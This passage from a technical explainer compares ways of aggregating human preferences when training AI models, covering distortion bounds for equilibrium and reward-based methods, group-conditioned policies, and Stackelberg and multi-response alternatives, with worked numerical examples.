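Matching may also be undesirable. Adding a duplicate of B would cut A's target share from 51% to 34%. And if 90% of people prefer one response and 10% the other, matching gives people their preferred response 82% of the time on average, compared with 90% for always giving the majority's response.

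### The worst-case loss of average welfare

A majority vote does not measure how much people care. In the colour example, suppose each person's first, second and third choices are worth 1, 0.5 and 0. Red then has an average value of 0.7 and blue only 0.6, because two people rank blue last and nobody ranks red last. On this assumption, the Borda winner serves people better than the Condorcet winner. Horwitz and colleagues object to equilibrium training on similar grounds, because a response that sharply divides people can have the same average win rate as one that nearly everyone finds acceptable.

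Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much average welfare each method can lose. In their model, each user assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1 and compares two responses according to Bradley–Terry, with log-odds equal to $\beta$ times the difference in that user's utilities. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio, with unlimited data, of the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces.

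If each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

The equilibrium achieves this bound. If users choose a response worth 0 over one worth 1 in 1% of comparisons, $\beta$ is about 4.6 and $D(\beta)$ is 2.34, so the equilibrium achieves at least 43% of the best possible average utility.

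| Method, with $\beta = 4.6$ | Any policy allowed | Policy must stay near the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| Bradley–Terry reward | between 2.34 and 5.50 | no comparable guarantee |

An example shows why some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 19% of users value one special response at 1 and the others at 0, while the remaining 81% value the special response at 0 and the others at 0.1. With $\beta = 4.6$, the minority's strong preference almost exactly offsets the majority's weak one, so each response wins about half the time in every pair. No method can tell from such data which response is special, even though its average utility is 0.19, compared with 0.08 for the others. Collecting several comparisons from each user could help in principle, because the same people would keep choosing the special response.

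The proof for the equilibrium is short. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4. Between 0 and $\beta$ it also lies above the straight line that joins its two endpoints, whose slope per unit of utility, divided by $\beta$, is $\ell = 1/(4D(\beta))$. Together these facts imply that, for utilities $u(x)$ and $u(y)$,

$$P(x \succ y) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \beta\left(\tfrac14 u(x) - \ell\,u(y)\right).$$

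The right side of the inequality is linear, so the inequality also holds for averages over users and policies. The equilibrium wins at least half the time against the policy with the highest average utility, so the left side is at least zero for that contest. That policy's average utility is therefore at most $1/(4\ell) = D(\beta)$ times the equilibrium's.

The same argument works if both players must stay within a given distance of the reference policy. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that the guarantee also extends to training with a penalty for moving away from the reference, but it then compares the trained policy only with policies that move no further. The guarantee is therefore weak for a policy that barely moves.

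Reward-based training can do much worse under such a limit. In a numerical version of an example from Gölz and colleagues, 96% of users value response Z at 1, X at 0.22 and Y at 0, while the other 4% value only Y, at 1. Suppose nearly all the comparisons in the data pair X or Y with Z. Y beats Z 4.9% of the time and X beats Z 4.6% of the time, so Y gets a higher reward than X, although X would win 70% of direct comparisons with Y. A reference policy that hardly ever produces Z leaves X and Y as the main options. Reward-based training then favours Y, which has an average utility of 0.04, even though the equilibrium policy would favour X, which has an average utility of 0.21.

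In theory, this kind of loss can grow exponentially with $\beta$, and it has no limit if the two responses in a pair are not sampled independently. But the example relies on comparisons that differ greatly from what the reference policy produces, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad reward-based training can be when the comparisons match that policy. Their bounds also describe worst cases. In the colour example with evenly spaced utilities, the reward-based choice is better.

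### Conditioning on the user

A randomized answer is hard to justify to someone who asks once and sees a single draw. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) defends randomizing in Condorcet's symmetric example, because always choosing one response would arbitrarily favour one of three equal groups. Randomizing treats the groups alike, but it gives each user their favourite only a third of the time. A policy that knew each user's group could give everyone their favourite every time.

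Modelling each group separately would also remove the cycle, so a single score per response would be enough within each group. Pooling labels from different contexts can also create disagreement that no individual has. For example, Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that an answer suited to a comedy show may be inappropriate at work. Separating the data does not always remove cycles. In an illustration from *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, one language group has a clear favourite among three models, but the other group's preferences still form a cycle.

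In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train one policy that takes a user's group memberships into account. The groups can overlap, but the developer has to specify them in advance. The goal is that, within each group, no fixed lottery beats the policy by more than a small margin on average. The $D(\beta)$ bound then applies to every group separately, and the distortion approaches 1 in groups whose members nearly all share a favourite that the policy is allowed to choose. The number of comparisons needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

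Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for an equilibrium policy that ignored groups. The test was small, and the benefit depends on the groups predicting preferences. If they don't, no method can improve on $D(\beta)$ in the worst case. On factual questions, giving each group the answer it prefers could also be worse than giving everyone the correct answer.

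### Other ways to choose a response

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* questions whether a worst-case equilibrium is the right goal, since it assumes an adversarial opponent. A chatbot's user is not usually trying to find a response that beats the chatbot's.

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) keeps the game but lets the players move in turn. A leader chooses a response, and a follower sees it and tries to improve on it. Without a penalty, this game has a solution that needs no randomization. In the running example, the leader chooses C, which has the best worst-case result of the three, and the follower replies with B, the only item that beats C. A chatbot could give C first and offer B to users who want another answer. But this doesn't help the minority in the 51% case. The leader chooses A, and the follower's best reply is also A, because repeating A gives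 a tie and B beats A only 49% of the time.

Showing several responses at once and letting the user choose would help. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) proves that with $k$ responses, a suitable policy can win at least $k/(k+1)$ of the time against any single response, which is two thirds when $k = 2$. Sampling repeatedly from the equilibrium policy does not achieve this. In the 51% case, the equilibrium policy would show A every time, whereas showing A and B together would give everyone the response they prefer.
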